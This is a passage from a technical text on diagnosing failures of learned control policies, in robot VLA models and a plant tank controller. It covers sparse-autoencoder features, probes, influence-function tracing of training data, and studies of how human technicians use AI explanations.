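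How much performance a plant would lose by using a short formula instead of a learned policy depends on the process. For the tank, the two would perform identically. In Bezold and colleagues' charts, the contributions of pressure and forecast demand to the compressor policy's output are close to straight lines, which suggests that a short formula might reproduce much of the policy's behavior. This remains untested because they compared the policy only with the installed controller, whose logic is proprietary. Before buying a policy, a plant could ask the vendor to fit a short formula to the same task, run both controllers in the same simulator and compare their energy use and errors.

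## Reading internal activations and tracing training data

When nobody can rewrite a policy as a short formula, engineers with full access to the network can still examine how it arrived at an action. They can search the policy's activations for recognisable quantities, or estimate which training examples made the policy act as it did. Nearly all published tests of these methods are on robots.

### Superposition

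The tank's network has two layers of 64 units, so each layer produces 64 numbers, called activations, for each observation. The activations change with the readings, while the weights stay fixed. Each layer of OpenVLA produces a list of 4,096 activations for every patch of the camera image, every word of the instruction and every part of the coming movement.

A network usually tracks more quantities than a layer has numbers, so it represents each quantity as a pattern across many numbers, and the patterns overlap. This overlap, called *superposition*, makes individual numbers hard to interpret. For example, there may be no single number that rises whenever the gripper holds something.

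Suppose a layer has only two numbers but has to represent three quantities:

- Low level: (1, 0)
- High demand: (−0.5, 0.87)
- New setpoint: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number changes in all three cases, so both numbers are needed to identify the quantity. This works only when one quantity is present. If all three are present at full strength, their patterns cancel and the layer outputs (0, 0). Superposition therefore suits quantities that rarely occur together.

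### The sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that engineers train on recorded activations to separate the overlapping patterns. It turns a list of activations x into a longer list of *features*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

α = ReLU(W × x + b)

x̂ = c + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each uᵢ is a pattern of length 1, and αᵢ is how strongly that pattern is present. Training adjusts W, b, c and the patterns to reduce

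loss = (squared length of x − x̂) + λ × (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. In the two-number example, α = (1, 0, 0) and α = (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) both rebuild the activation (1, 0) exactly. The second term equals λ for the first solution and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the solution with a single feature. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

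The training uses no labels, so the features have no names. The reconstruction is also incomplete. In one group of OpenVLA tasks, Ahmed and colleagues' autoencoder left 22 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained when objects started in new places. A diagnosis based on the features cannot use the unexplained part.

### How MIND names a feature

Ahmed and colleagues call their method MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis). For OpenVLA, they trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on recorded successful and failed runs. About 50 features were active at a time.

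They then fixed a list of concepts. Some describe the state of the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "gripper closes next". The simulator marks every moment at which each concept is true. Two ratios measure how well a concept fits a feature:

precision = (firings at which the concept is true) ÷ (all firings)

recall = (firings at which the concept is true) ÷ (all moments at which the concept is true)

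If a feature fires 200 times, 190 of them just before the gripper closes, its precision for "gripper closes next" is 0.95. If the recordings contain 1,000 moments just before the gripper closes, the feature's recall is 0.19. A feature gets a name only if its precision for a concept is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05 and it has fired at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature takes the name of the one with the highest recall.

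The name then has to pass the same test on runs that were not used to choose it. The feature has to fire in at least five of those runs, and no single run may supply more than half of the firings. Depending on the group of tasks, 15 to 31 OpenVLA features kept the name of a decision and 13 to 28 kept the name of a state. No name passed when the researchers applied the same rule to the network's own units, to random patterns or to an untrained copy of OpenVLA.

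Because the recall requirement is low, a feature called "bowl grasped" may be inactive at 95 percent of the moments when the robot is holding the bowl, so its inactivity is much weaker evidence than its firing. MIND pools all features that share a name, which helps, but some of its explanations depend on a concept that never appeared.

### Checking a name by clamping

A feature might fire whenever the arm is about to move left without causing the movement. To test for causation, Ahmed and colleagues *clamped* features for decisions, holding each at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the policy controlled a simulated robot. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of the 14 movements tested. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. Clamping other features or random patterns had little effect.

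In π0.5, a later relative of the π0 policy, clamping the feature for movement in one direction unexpectedly reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 percent. Classifiers trained directly on labelled movements showed the same reversal, so the researchers attribute it to how π0.5 encodes its decisions rather than to a mislabelled feature. The feature still predicts the movement, but an engineer who amplified it as a repair would send the arm the opposite way.

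The clamping tests did not cover features for states, or the physical robot.

### From a score to a written note

For each named feature, MIND records whether it is on, how much of the time it has been on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on or off recently. A weighted sum turns these numbers, z, into a failure score:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₀

Training sets the weights w by comparing successful runs with the parts of failed runs that came after something went wrong. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three consecutive frames. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5 percent of the successful training runs would trigger the alarm.

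Because the score is a sum, the program can divide its rise exactly among the numbers that caused it:

s − s̄ = w₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + w₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + …

The bars mark averages over successful runs. Suppose "gripper closes next" is on 10 percent of the time in successful runs but has now been on 60 percent of the time, and its weight is 4. It adds 4 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 2 to the score. If "bowl grasped" is usually on half the time but has stayed off, and its weight is −3, it adds −3 × (0 − 0.5) = 1.5. MIND adds up the contributions for each concept and ranks the concepts by their totals, so the closing decision comes first and the missing grasp second.

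A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then writes a short note. It receives the robot's instruction, when each concept was on, what a successful run would normally show by then, and the ranked list, but no images. Its prompt includes a rule against mentioning other concepts.

MIND is meant to distinguish failures that look the same on video. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, the policy may have estimated the bowl's position incorrectly, or it may have closed the gripper too early. If "gripper closes next" is on while "gripper near bowl" is off, MIND reports an early closure. If both are on while the gripper is still too far away, an incorrect position estimate would be the more likely explanation.

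The second reading has a problem. The naming rule lets a feature keep the name "gripper near bowl" only if the gripper really is near the bowl at least nine out of ten times the feature fires. A feature that followed the policy's mistaken estimate would become less precise with every mistake and might lose the name. The clamping tests also did not establish that closing the gripper depends on this feature. The distinction between the two failures is therefore plausible but not yet confirmed.

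### How well the features detect failure

The usual measure of such an alarm is the *AUROC*, which *SAFE* also used. It is how often a failed run scores higher than a successful one, and guessing gives 0.5. Ahmed and colleagues compared a monitor that read only named features with one that read the full activation.

| Policy and task | Named features | Full activation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated, three groups of tasks | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 |
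| π0.5, simulated, four tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

A monitor restricted to named features loses little accuracy. For π0.5 in simulation, it raised false alarms on 3 percent of the 88 successful runs, compared with 6 percent for a monitor using the full activation, a difference of about two runs. It also caught 99 percent of failures instead of 95 percent, typically 10 steps after they began instead of 25.

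In simulation, the π0.5 monitor used decision trees instead of a weighted sum, so its score does not divide exactly among concepts.

On the real robot, all four main results are too uncertain to distinguish from guessing. Of the other monitors chosen beforehand, the best reached 0.84 on the stove task and 0.70 on the cups. The researchers blame the recordings, in which an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. As a result, only 9 to 14 percent of the frames in a failing attempt showed the failure, compared with about 65 percent for OpenVLA in simulation.

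They also checked whether the robot had simply made too few attempts. When they trained the OpenVLA monitor on equally small samples, its median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. But those samples used features and names from the full set of simulated runs, so the test does not show whether a small number of real recordings also produces poorer features.

An alarm that sounds after a failure has begun may come too late to prevent it. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured this by restoring saved moments from simulated OpenVLA runs and letting the policy continue from each one several times. They defined the *point of no return* as the moment after which the estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10 percent.

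Over whole runs, autoencoder features predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.81, and the full activation scored 0.80. Before the point of no return, the features scored 0.71. With a low threshold, the alarm caught 88 percent of failures in time but also sounded in 64 percent of successful runs. With a high threshold, those figures fell to 33 and 14 percent. Some of the early signal could reflect task difficulty, since OpenVLA succeeded in 80 percent of runs on one task and 12 percent on another.

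### How well the notes name the failure

An alarm can be correct even when its explanation is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues compared the failure type stated in each note with the simulator's record. The notes were right for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and a mechanical rule applied to the same list of concepts was right for 16. For π0.5 in simulation, the notes were right for 33 percent and the rule for 36 percent.

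On the real stove task, the robot's hand hid the lid in 3 of the 11 failures, so nobody could score them. Of the other 8, the note was right for 3 and the rule was right for 4. Most errors confused a lid the robot had never grasped with one it had failed to place, because features for holding the lid had fired briefly in attempts where the robot never grasped it.

The language model's answers mostly matched its input. For OpenVLA, 85 to 89 percent of its answers about the grasp, hold, placement and movement agreed with the record. But the prompt also included the rule's classification of the failure, and the model repeated it in 41 of the 48 cases, so the note does not give a technician an independent second opinion.

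The researchers conclude that the list of concepts is the limiting factor, because it leaves out stages of the task that distinguish one type of failure from another. The rule's similar score supports this conclusion, since a better writer could not recover information missing from the record, but it doesn't show that a longer list would be enough. For π0.5, they report that simple classifiers could not find those stages in the part of the network that produces movements.

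Rogers and colleagues look for features that are unusually active in failed or successful runs, rather than using a fixed list. They extract the moments when the activity rises and have a vision-language model describe them. Of the 30 runs in which one such feature was most active, 29 failed. The researchers saw that the feature was most active when the robot was almost motionless beside its target.

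Each description was tested on how well it predicted which new clips would activate its feature. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the descriptions were shuffled among the features. One description, of an open gripper approaching a coffee pot, scored only 0.42. Free-form descriptions can cover events that nobody listed, but someone has to check each of them.

### Probes for known quantities

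Engineers who know which quantity they want can skip the autoencoder and train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads one labelled quantity from the activations. On the real stove task, Ahmed and colleagues found that probes could read every concept on their list, with a median AUROC of 0.998 in the part of π0.5 that processes images and words. In that same part, at the position where the researchers read states and next actions, the autoencoder's features kept names for only 14 concepts, so the network contained information that no single feature isolated.

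In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Yang and Mokalla used probes to predict π0.5's failures on simulated tasks. The most useful signal was the confidence of a probe for movement direction. Probes for gripper state were weaker. The researchers also trained probes on random labels and concluded that meaningful labels were important for the signal. A technician can learn more from this kind of signal than from the single-score alarms described earlier, because it concerns a known quantity, but it doesn't show why that quantity changed.

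### General or memorised features

A feature is more useful for diagnosis if it means the same thing in many situations. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found few such features. They classed most as memorised, meaning that they respond to a particular recording or scene. The memorised share was 89 percent in a π0.5 model trained further on the large and varied DROID set of recordings, 97 percent in one trained on the LIBERO tasks, and 99.6 percent in OpenVLA.

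They labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and trained a classifier to sort the rest. For LIBERO, it calculates

q = −4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × strength − 0.36 × duration

Onsets is the number of times the feature switches on in a run where it appears, and coverage is the share of runs in which it appears. Strength is its average peak, and duration is the average length of an active period as a share of the run. The feature counts as general if q is above zero.

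A feature that appears in 90 percent of runs, switches on twice in each, and has a strength of 0.5 and a duration of 0.1 gets q = 1.4 and is classed as general. A feature with the same strength and duration that switches on once in every run gets −0.3 and is classed as memorised, even though a feature for completing the task might behave like that. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that some features that look general but fire only at the beginning or end of a run fit neither class.

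Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features comes from the earlier study's procedure. They say the study averaged all the lists of activations for a frame before training the autoencoder, and that a person named each feature by looking at the runs where it fired. MIND keeps the lists separate and tests every name on new runs, including runs of a task it has never processed.

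The two sets of results conflict less than the argument suggests. In OpenVLA, MIND's surviving names cover at most 59 of 16,384 features, or 0.4 percent, which is about the share the earlier study classified as general. But a feature without a name is not necessarily memorised, since it may follow something outside MIND's list. MIND shows that some features in a VLA policy keep their meaning in new situations, but not that most do.

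More varied training data may help. The share of memorised features was lower with DROID, which has 1,545 tasks, than with LIBERO, which has 130, although part of the difference may come from using a separate classifier for each dataset. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since combined the same four measurements with three others to compare robot models.

If a robot misses a bracket while a memorised feature, one tied to a single training recording, is strongly active, it may be repeating the movement from that recording. Swann and colleagues suggest an alarm based on this idea but have not tested one. They also found that amplifying general features often had the expected effect. When they amplified a feature for lining up above an object, the robot hovered there without grasping it. Many other features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects.

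### Small process-control networks

Nobody appears to have published a test of a sparse autoencoder on a process-plant controller. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues warn that findings about language models do not transfer easily to VLA policies, and a tank controller differs even more from a language model. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang examined three robot policies with autoencoders and probes. The smallest has 80 million parameters, about 18,000 times the number of weights in the tank's network.

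The closest match in size is in chemistry. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies an autoencoder to a layer of 256 numbers in a policy that designs molecules. The autoencoder compresses these numbers into 128 features instead of expanding them.

The tank's network has 64 units per layer and only three inputs, so it may have little superposition to undo, and a simpler tool might be enough. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) approximates a small network by straight lines around one operating point, as a control engineer would approximate a machine. On the tank, this would give the same 0.5 volts for each litre per minute of demand as the gradients did, and also show which units carry the signal. Alternatively, developers could build the policy as a polynomial with few terms, as *HypEMBER* (2026) describes, and read the terms directly.

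Like the Shapley values, activations can't reveal the smaller pump in Case A or distinguish Case B from Case C once the tank has settled.

A policy with a memory of recent voltages and levels might carry an internal estimate of pump strength if its developers had trained it on many pumps. They could train a probe to read that estimate because the simulator supplies the true pump strength. In Case A, an accurate probe would read 1.6, the correct value. In Case B, the faulty meter makes 5 volts appear to balance a demand of 7.5, so the same probe would read about 1.5 and the technician would suspect a healthy pump. The developers would have to vary the meter as well as the pump in training, and even then the settled readings could not show which of the two had changed.

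### Tracing an action to its training examples

A policy gets its behaviour from its training, so another way to explain an action is to identify the examples responsible. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the policy and compare. With thousands of examples, that would take far too long. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining:

influence of z = −∇f × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z)

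Here z is a training example, and ∇ℓ(z) describes how the policy's error on that example changes when each weight changes slightly. ∇f describes how the same small changes affect f, the result of interest, such as the voltage at a certain moment. H is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the error over all the training data curves as the weights change. The formula gives the influence of z, which is the rate at which f would change if z counted for more in training. Removing one of n examples changes f by about −1/n times its influence.

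Suppose a policy has a single weight, which is the voltage it gives at normal demand. It learns this weight from four recordings of operators who chose 5, 5, 5 and 6 volts. If the error is half the squared difference, training settles on the average, 5.25 volts. Both ∇f and H are 1, and ∇ℓ for the last recording is 5.25 − 6 = −0.75, so its influence is 0.75. The formula predicts that removing this recording would lower the voltage by 0.75 ÷ 4, or about 0.19 volts. Retraining on the other three lowers it by 0.25, to 5 volts. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, and it improves with more examples.

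*TUCO* (2026), which applies the formula to simulated robot demonstrations, states that the errors must change smoothly with the weights and that H must have an inverse. Large networks often violate these conditions. H is also very large, with about 20 million entries even for the tank's 4,481 weights. Practical methods therefore use approximations.

### CUPID

*Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses influence functions to choose robot demonstrations that reduce the policy's error on other recordings. But a policy can imitate recordings closely and still fail when its own actions determine what it meets next. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead estimate how each demonstration affects the success of complete runs:

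influence of a demonstration = average over runs of (R ÷ T) × (sum of action influences)

R is +1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one, and T is the number of steps. Each action influence estimates how much one step of the demonstration raised the probability of one action in the run. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed runs more likely. It may still be flawless, since every demonstration in the study completed its task.

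In the experiment most like Case A, a real robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which the robot's cameras could not detect, and sliding became unreliable. The policy always slid the bin, and it failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations. After retraining on the data CUPID selected, the policy succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of 25 runs.

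In another task, the robot had to pull a book out either upward or sideways, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the sideways pull usually occurred in front of a white background. With that background, the policy often pulled sideways and dropped the upper book. It succeeded in 44 percent of runs. CUPID gave low scores to demonstrations with a sideways pull and a white background, and retraining without them raised success to 84 percent. A competing method that compared successful and failed runs appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book.

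Unlike a written note, these attributions can be tested by retraining. Two methods that selected demonstrations by quality chose different data, and the policies trained on those data kept sliding the bin. However, CUPID only identifies the demonstrations, so a person has to look at them and notice that they share the white background.

The method also requires repeated runs with known outcomes. Agia and colleagues used 25 runs for each real task and 100 for each simulated one. On the tank, 25 runs from the start of Case A to the low alarm would take about 33 hours. The calculation takes about as much computing as training the policy. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, so a low score is not always a reason to delete a demonstration.

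### Data that were never there

Agia's dissertation presents this kind of tracing as a basis for diagnosis, but tracing can only rank examples that exist. In the bin task, a third of the demonstrations already used the better strategy of picking the bin up, and CUPID had to give them more weight. If every demonstration had slid the bin, CUPID would still have produced a ranking, but no selection from it could have taught the robot to pick the bin up.

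Case A is a failure of that sort. Suppose the tank's policy had learned from recordings of operators, all made with the old pump. An influence calculation for the 5 volts the policy first gave the new pump would probably rank ordinary recordings at a demand of about 10 litres per minute highest, and each of those shows a correct action. The policy fails because no recording contains a weaker pump, and the calculation can't show this because a missing recording has no ∇ℓ(z) to put into the formula.

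Someone who suspects the gap in the training data can make a recording with the new pump and compute its influence. Agia and colleagues use the formula this way to choose among newly collected demonstrations. The formula can therefore estimate the value of a missing example, but only after someone has thought of it and produced it. The technician can find out more quickly that k was always 2 by reading the vendor's description of the training range.

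CUPID's formula applies only to imitation learning, but the tank's actual policy, like the one at Yokkaichi, was trained by reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, the policy generates its own examples, and the developer may not keep them. In Case A, the relevant factor is a single constant in the simulator, which affected every example equally.

### Who holds the weights and the data

These methods require more access than a plant technician normally has.

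| Method | Access to the network | Runs | Training data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | Activations at every step | Successful and failed | None | A label for each concept at each moment |
| Probe for a known quantity | Activations at every step | Enough to cover the quantity | None | Labels for that quantity |
| CUPID | The weights | About 25 to 100, with outcomes | All the demonstrations | About as much computing as training |

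The plant has logs of the controller's runs, and the vendor usually has the weights, the simulator and any demonstrations. A VLA policy may involve a third party, because one company trains the general model and another trains it further for a particular factory. The second company has its own demonstrations but may never have had the original training data. Anyone can read activations from a model with published weights, such as OpenVLA, but the weights don't come with recordings from a customer's site.

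Companies have begun to sell this work to developers. On its *Robotics & Vision* page, Goodfire offers to trace failures to particular training sequences for companies that train or adapt models. The page gives no success rates. A plant would probably get this analysis through its vendor. Before buying, the plant could ask whether the vendor keeps the demonstrations and every released version of the weights, and how soon the vendor would analyse a failure.

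The plant's part is to record the failure. The stove and cup tests suggest that two seconds of failure are too little for a monitor to learn from, but staff can't leave a dangerous fault running to collect more. A tank that takes 80 minutes to reach its low alarm leaves a longer record, if the plant saves the policy's exact inputs. If the policy has no randomness, a vendor with the same weights can recompute its activations from those inputs.

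## Whether an explanation helps the technician

The technician at the tank has to decide what to do about a failure, perhaps within half an hour. Failure notes, Shapley values, counterfactuals and lists of training examples all explain something about the failure, but an explanation can be convincing or even true without helping the technician decide.

### Plausible, faithful and usable

An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds right to the person reading it. In Case A, the replacement pump delivers 1.6 litres per minute per volt instead of 2, though it is new and meets its data sheet. An assistant might wrongly write that the pump has worn, and most technicians would find this convincing because pumps wear and the trends fit.

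An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly identifies what produced the behaviour. The Shapley values for Case A correctly show that the policy added 1.25 volts because the level was 25 cm low. The technician learns little from this, since a leaking tank would give the same values.

An explanation is *usable* if it changes which action the technician should take. The explanation "Engineers trained the policy with a pump of 2 litres per minute per volt, and this one delivers 1.6" is usable because the technician learns from it not to order another pump of the same model. The explanation about wear also changes what the technician does, but for the worse.

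An explanation can be usable without mentioning the network. In Case B, the technician can repair the tank after learning that the flow meter reads 7.5 litres per minute while a portable meter reads 10.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, use a formula that can make this definition exact. Their support system for control rooms gives each possible action a an expected utility:

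EU(a) = sum over causes h of U(a, h) × P(h | ε)

P(h | ε) is the probability of cause h given the evidence ε, and U(a, h) is the value of taking action a if h is the cause. An explanation is usable if it shifts the probabilities enough that a different action scores highest.

Suppose the tank has settled with the readings that Cases B and C share, so either the flow meter has drifted or the pump is weak. The technician has no portable meter. Recalibrating the flow meter takes one hour and replacing the pump takes six. A technician who starts with the wrong repair has to do the other one as well. If both causes are equally likely, starting with the meter takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4 hours on average, and starting with the pump takes 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.5 hours.

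An explanation that raises the probability of a faulty meter to 90 percent doesn't help the technician here, because they should check the meter first anyway. They should check the pump first only if that probability falls below about 14 percent. A record showing that someone calibrated the meter yesterday might lower it that far, but an analysis of the network would not.

### What each action requires

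The technician can choose among several actions on site, and each requires different knowledge of the failure.

| Action | What the technician has to know | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate or replace a sensor | Which sensor is wrong, and by how much | The flow meter in Case B |
| Restore a part | Which part departs from its specification | The weak pump in Case C |
| Switch to the fallback controller | That the loop is failing and the fallback can run it | The PI controller in Cases A, B and C |
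| Narrow the operating limits | Which condition causes the failure, and at what value it becomes serious | A limit on demand in Case A |
| Collect data | Which condition the training data lack | Runs with the new pump at several demands |
| Call the vendor | That the plant's parts meet their specifications, and which policy version was running | The new pump's data sheet and the saved log |

A technician needs the least knowledge to switch to the fallback and the most to call the vendor with a useful report, because the report requires first ruling out the sensors and the other parts.

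Narrowing the limits can help while the plant waits for a permanent repair. In Case A, the level settles 2.5 cm below the setpoint for each litre per minute of demand. If the operators keep demand below 8 litres per minute, the level stays above the low alarm at 180 cm. The same limit would not help in Case B if the meter always reads 2.5 litres per minute too low, because the level then settles 25 cm below the setpoint at any demand.

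### What one sentence can correct

People can sometimes correct a failure without knowing its cause. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, tested this on two frozen VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. They ran both on 90 simulated household tasks with unfamiliar instructions. One person sorted the failing instructions, 73 for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for π0.5, into four types. The table shows the percentage of failing instructions in each type.

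| Type of failure | What the robot does | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the bowl in the middle of the camera image when asked for the middle bowl in a row | 47 | 50 |
| Perception failure | Takes a can when asked for the milk | 25 | 22 |
| Execution misalignment | Goes to the right object but reaches too far or pushes too weakly | 23 | 22 |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first part of the task and abandons the second | 5 | 7 |

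Kwon and colleagues argue that a short correction can fix only execution misalignment, because the robot already has the right target and plan. A person watches one failed run and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini, a small language model, converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window. The program then adds a push δ to the policy's own action a during that window:

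corrected action = a + δ

"Slightly" means 30 to 50 percent of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 50 to 80 percent, and "much" means 80 to 100 percent. Outside the window, δ is zero and the policy acts alone.

In the test on a real robot arm, the researchers moved the robot's base, and the policy began to miss its grasps. In each of two conditions with a familiar object, it succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts without a correction and in all 30 with one. With a new object, a correction raised its successes from 2 to 24 of 30. Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten attempts. On two longer tasks, folding a shirt and stacking boxes, the policy failed in all 30 attempts both with and without a correction.

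The gains in simulation were smaller. The corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. Kwon and colleagues did not compare the corrections with running the policy again without them, so some of the recoveries may have been luck.

A correction can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. Its overall gain is

gain = p × ρ − (1 − p) × β

where p is the share of runs that fail without it, ρ is the share of those failures that it fixes, and β is the share of successes that it breaks. On a task with a microwave, the policy failed in 9 of 50 runs. The correction fixed 5 of these failures but broke 8 of the 41 successes, so using it every time would have meant three fewer successes.

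A fixed correction to the tank's voltage would have a similar weakness. In Case A, an extra 1.25 volts returns the level to 200 cm at a demand of 10 litres per minute. If demand rises to 12, the policy's 6 volts plus the extra 1.25 give 7.25 volts, but this pump needs 7.5, and the level settles at 195 cm. The technician would have to know about the pump to choose a correction that works at every demand.

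The researchers also gave GPT-5 mini the same videos and asked it to write corrections. It recovered none of the simulated failures in up to ten attempts at each. They conclude that people contribute a sense of how large an error was and when it happened. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the researchers tested only one small model with a simple prompt. They expect stronger models to have the same difficulty because GPT-6 Astra makes errors in lift height and timing when it controls a robot, but they did not test it at writing corrections. The people in the experiment also had an advantage because they were the researchers themselves and knew how the method would turn their words into movements.

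### How well people name what changed

In earlier research, *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift* (Peng, Ho and colleagues, 2022), people diagnosed a policy's failure before anyone tried to repair it. They had to distinguish a goal failure, in which the policy has misunderstood what to do, from a policy failure, in which it has the right goal but doesn't know how to reach it. A developer would choose different additional training for each. The policy produced a masked version of the camera image to indicate how it was representing the task. Participants identified the type of failure significantly better with this image than from the policy's actions alone.

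The follow-up study, *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), asked participants to identify something closer to a cause. Twenty people, few of whom had worked with machine learning, were each given 12 failures of simulated agents that had to reach a coloured goal, unlock a door or put an object in its place. For each failure, they had to pick from a list what had changed in the scene, such as the colour of the goal.

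To help people diagnose a failure, a program searched for the smallest change to the scene that would make the policy act as a competent person would. It then played the successful run, called a counterfactual, beside the failed one. In all three environments, people named the right change significantly more often with the counterfactual than without it. The improvement was largest with the robot arm, which had the most possible answers. In a small pilot without counterfactuals, none of the five participants did better than chance.

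Part of the improvement may come from the order of the questions. As the researchers describe it, people first answered after watching only the failure, then answered the same questions again with the counterfactual. The search relied on a perfect demonstration and a list of everything it could change. In Case A, an equivalent search for the tank could run the policy with the old pump in the simulator, find that the level stays at 200 cm and identify pump strength as the cause, but only if someone had already put pump strength on the list.

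### Studies in control rooms

Kim and colleagues did not include operators in their test of *TalkToAgent*. There seems to be no controlled study in which operators or maintenance staff used explanations to diagnose a learned policy that was controlling a plant.

In the most closely related experiment, by Abbas and colleagues, 47 participants worked in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Each handled three faults, such as a failed nitrogen supply that lets the pressure in a tank drop, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. All participants had the recovery procedures on screen. One of the two groups also had a suggestion box that showed the root cause, sometimes before the alarm sounded, and listed the steps to take.

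When a step required someone to set a controller by hand, a policy trained by reinforcement learning calculated the value. The box displayed that value only if it fell within a range given by a separate model that the researchers had built from expert knowledge and physical equations. Otherwise, the box displayed the range. A plant could add a similar check to a learned policy that controls a valve directly.

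The results suggest that the box reduced the workload people reported and made them more aware of the situation. Participants who strayed further from the suggested values tended to have worse outcomes. But the researchers treated the suggestions as ideal, so the experiment can't show what people would do with a wrong one. The box gave the cause and the remedy together, so it is unclear whether knowing the cause helped. All the faults were in the plant, and the policy only gave advice.

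Abbas and colleagues also summarise an experiment in which 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear power plant. A support system reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25 percent. Staff can follow a procedure without knowing the cause of the event, so the experiment is closer to a test of usable advice than of diagnosis.

In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) assigned 30 people to an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person diagnosed anomalies in one session with explanations and one without. People performed better and reported more trust and confidence when they had explanations. The agent's accuracy affected their performance but had no significant effect on their trust. The study had so few people at each level of accuracy that it could have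 missed a small effect on trust, but the result suggests that users may not notice when an agent is unreliable.

Instruments could perhaps warn that a person is about to make a bad decision. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a formaldehyde plant simulator with four arrangements of operator support and found that some behaviour helped predict how well people would respond to alarms. A supervisor could use such behaviour as a sign to step in, although it would not identify the fault in the plant.

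### When the explanation is wrong

People who work with automation can make an *error of omission* by failing to act on a correct signal, or an *error of commission* by relying on a flawed system, such as replacing a healthy pump because an assistant wrongly diagnosed wear. According to the research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people monitor less carefully when a system is highly reliable, particularly if it does not explain its behaviour.

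Some of the clearest figures on wrong advice come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

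Today's failure notes could give a technician wrong suggestions even more often, since MIND's notes were right about the type of failure only about a third of the time in simulation. But the technician can check a suggestion by measuring the pump's flow with a bucket, while the radiologists had only the image and the suggestion. A plant can therefore reduce the danger by requiring a physical test before anyone replaces a part.

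Studies disagree on whether an explanation makes people better at rejecting wrong advice. In *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 checks for product defects. Those who had heatmaps showing the basis for the AI's verdict did better than those who had only the verdict. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), correct AI advice improved people's performance, but wrong advice reduced it or made no difference, with or without an explanation. The researchers found little over-reliance and suggest that people may have stayed alert because the AI was often wrong. If so, technicians at a plant whose policy rarely fails would not have that reason to stay alert.

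Clinicians in a study published in August 2026 performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), a trade-press report. They also relied on the AI more if the explanation appeared before they had formed their own view. The findings suggest that users should commit to a hypothesis before seeing the AI's answer. A technician could do this in a minute by writing down the suspected part and the reading that would confirm it.

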